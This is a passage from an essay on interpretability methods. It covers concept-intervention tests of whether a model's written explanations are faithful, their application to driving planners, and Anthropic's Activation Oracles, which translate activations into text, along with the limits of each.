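The method also needs a list of concepts, even though the explanations it tests are free text. The helper model finds the concepts in the wording of the question, so it could easily miss an influence such as the order of the answer choices. An explanation can then score well while omitting the real cause. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that correlated concepts are also a problem and suggest that future work change several concepts at once.

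For a driving model, an experimenter could remove the objects in a scene one at a time, whether or not the written reason names them, and measure how far the trajectory moves instead of how much the answers shift. This could reveal that a planner responds to a parked van that is missing from its written reason. It would not show whether the planner responds to the shape of the road unless the experimenter also thought to change the road.

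### Translating activations into text

Another approach uses a language model to describe a model's internal activity, and ignores what the model writes about itself. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic presented *Activation Oracles*, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations in plain language. If such a tool worked on a driving planner, an engineer could give it the activations from an unexplained stop and ask what the planner had registered ahead. The answer could include a concept that nobody had listed in advance, and it wouldn't depend on how the planner had learned to justify its actions.

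A model that translates the planner's activations into sentences would still have the weaknesses of a probe. A correct translation wouldn't show that the planner used the information, and the translator might infer something that the planner never computed. For example, if the activations indicate traffic cones and a queue in the next lane, a capable language model could reasonably guess that there is a stopped vehicle. Readers would find it hard to tell that this was a guess, because the translator writes just as fluently when it is wrong. As with naming discovered concepts, the translator also has to describe whatever is there in human words, even if no existing word fits.

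Activation Oracles also describe the activity of language models, which are trained on text. The activity of a planner trained only to turn sensor readings into trajectories would probably be harder to put into words.
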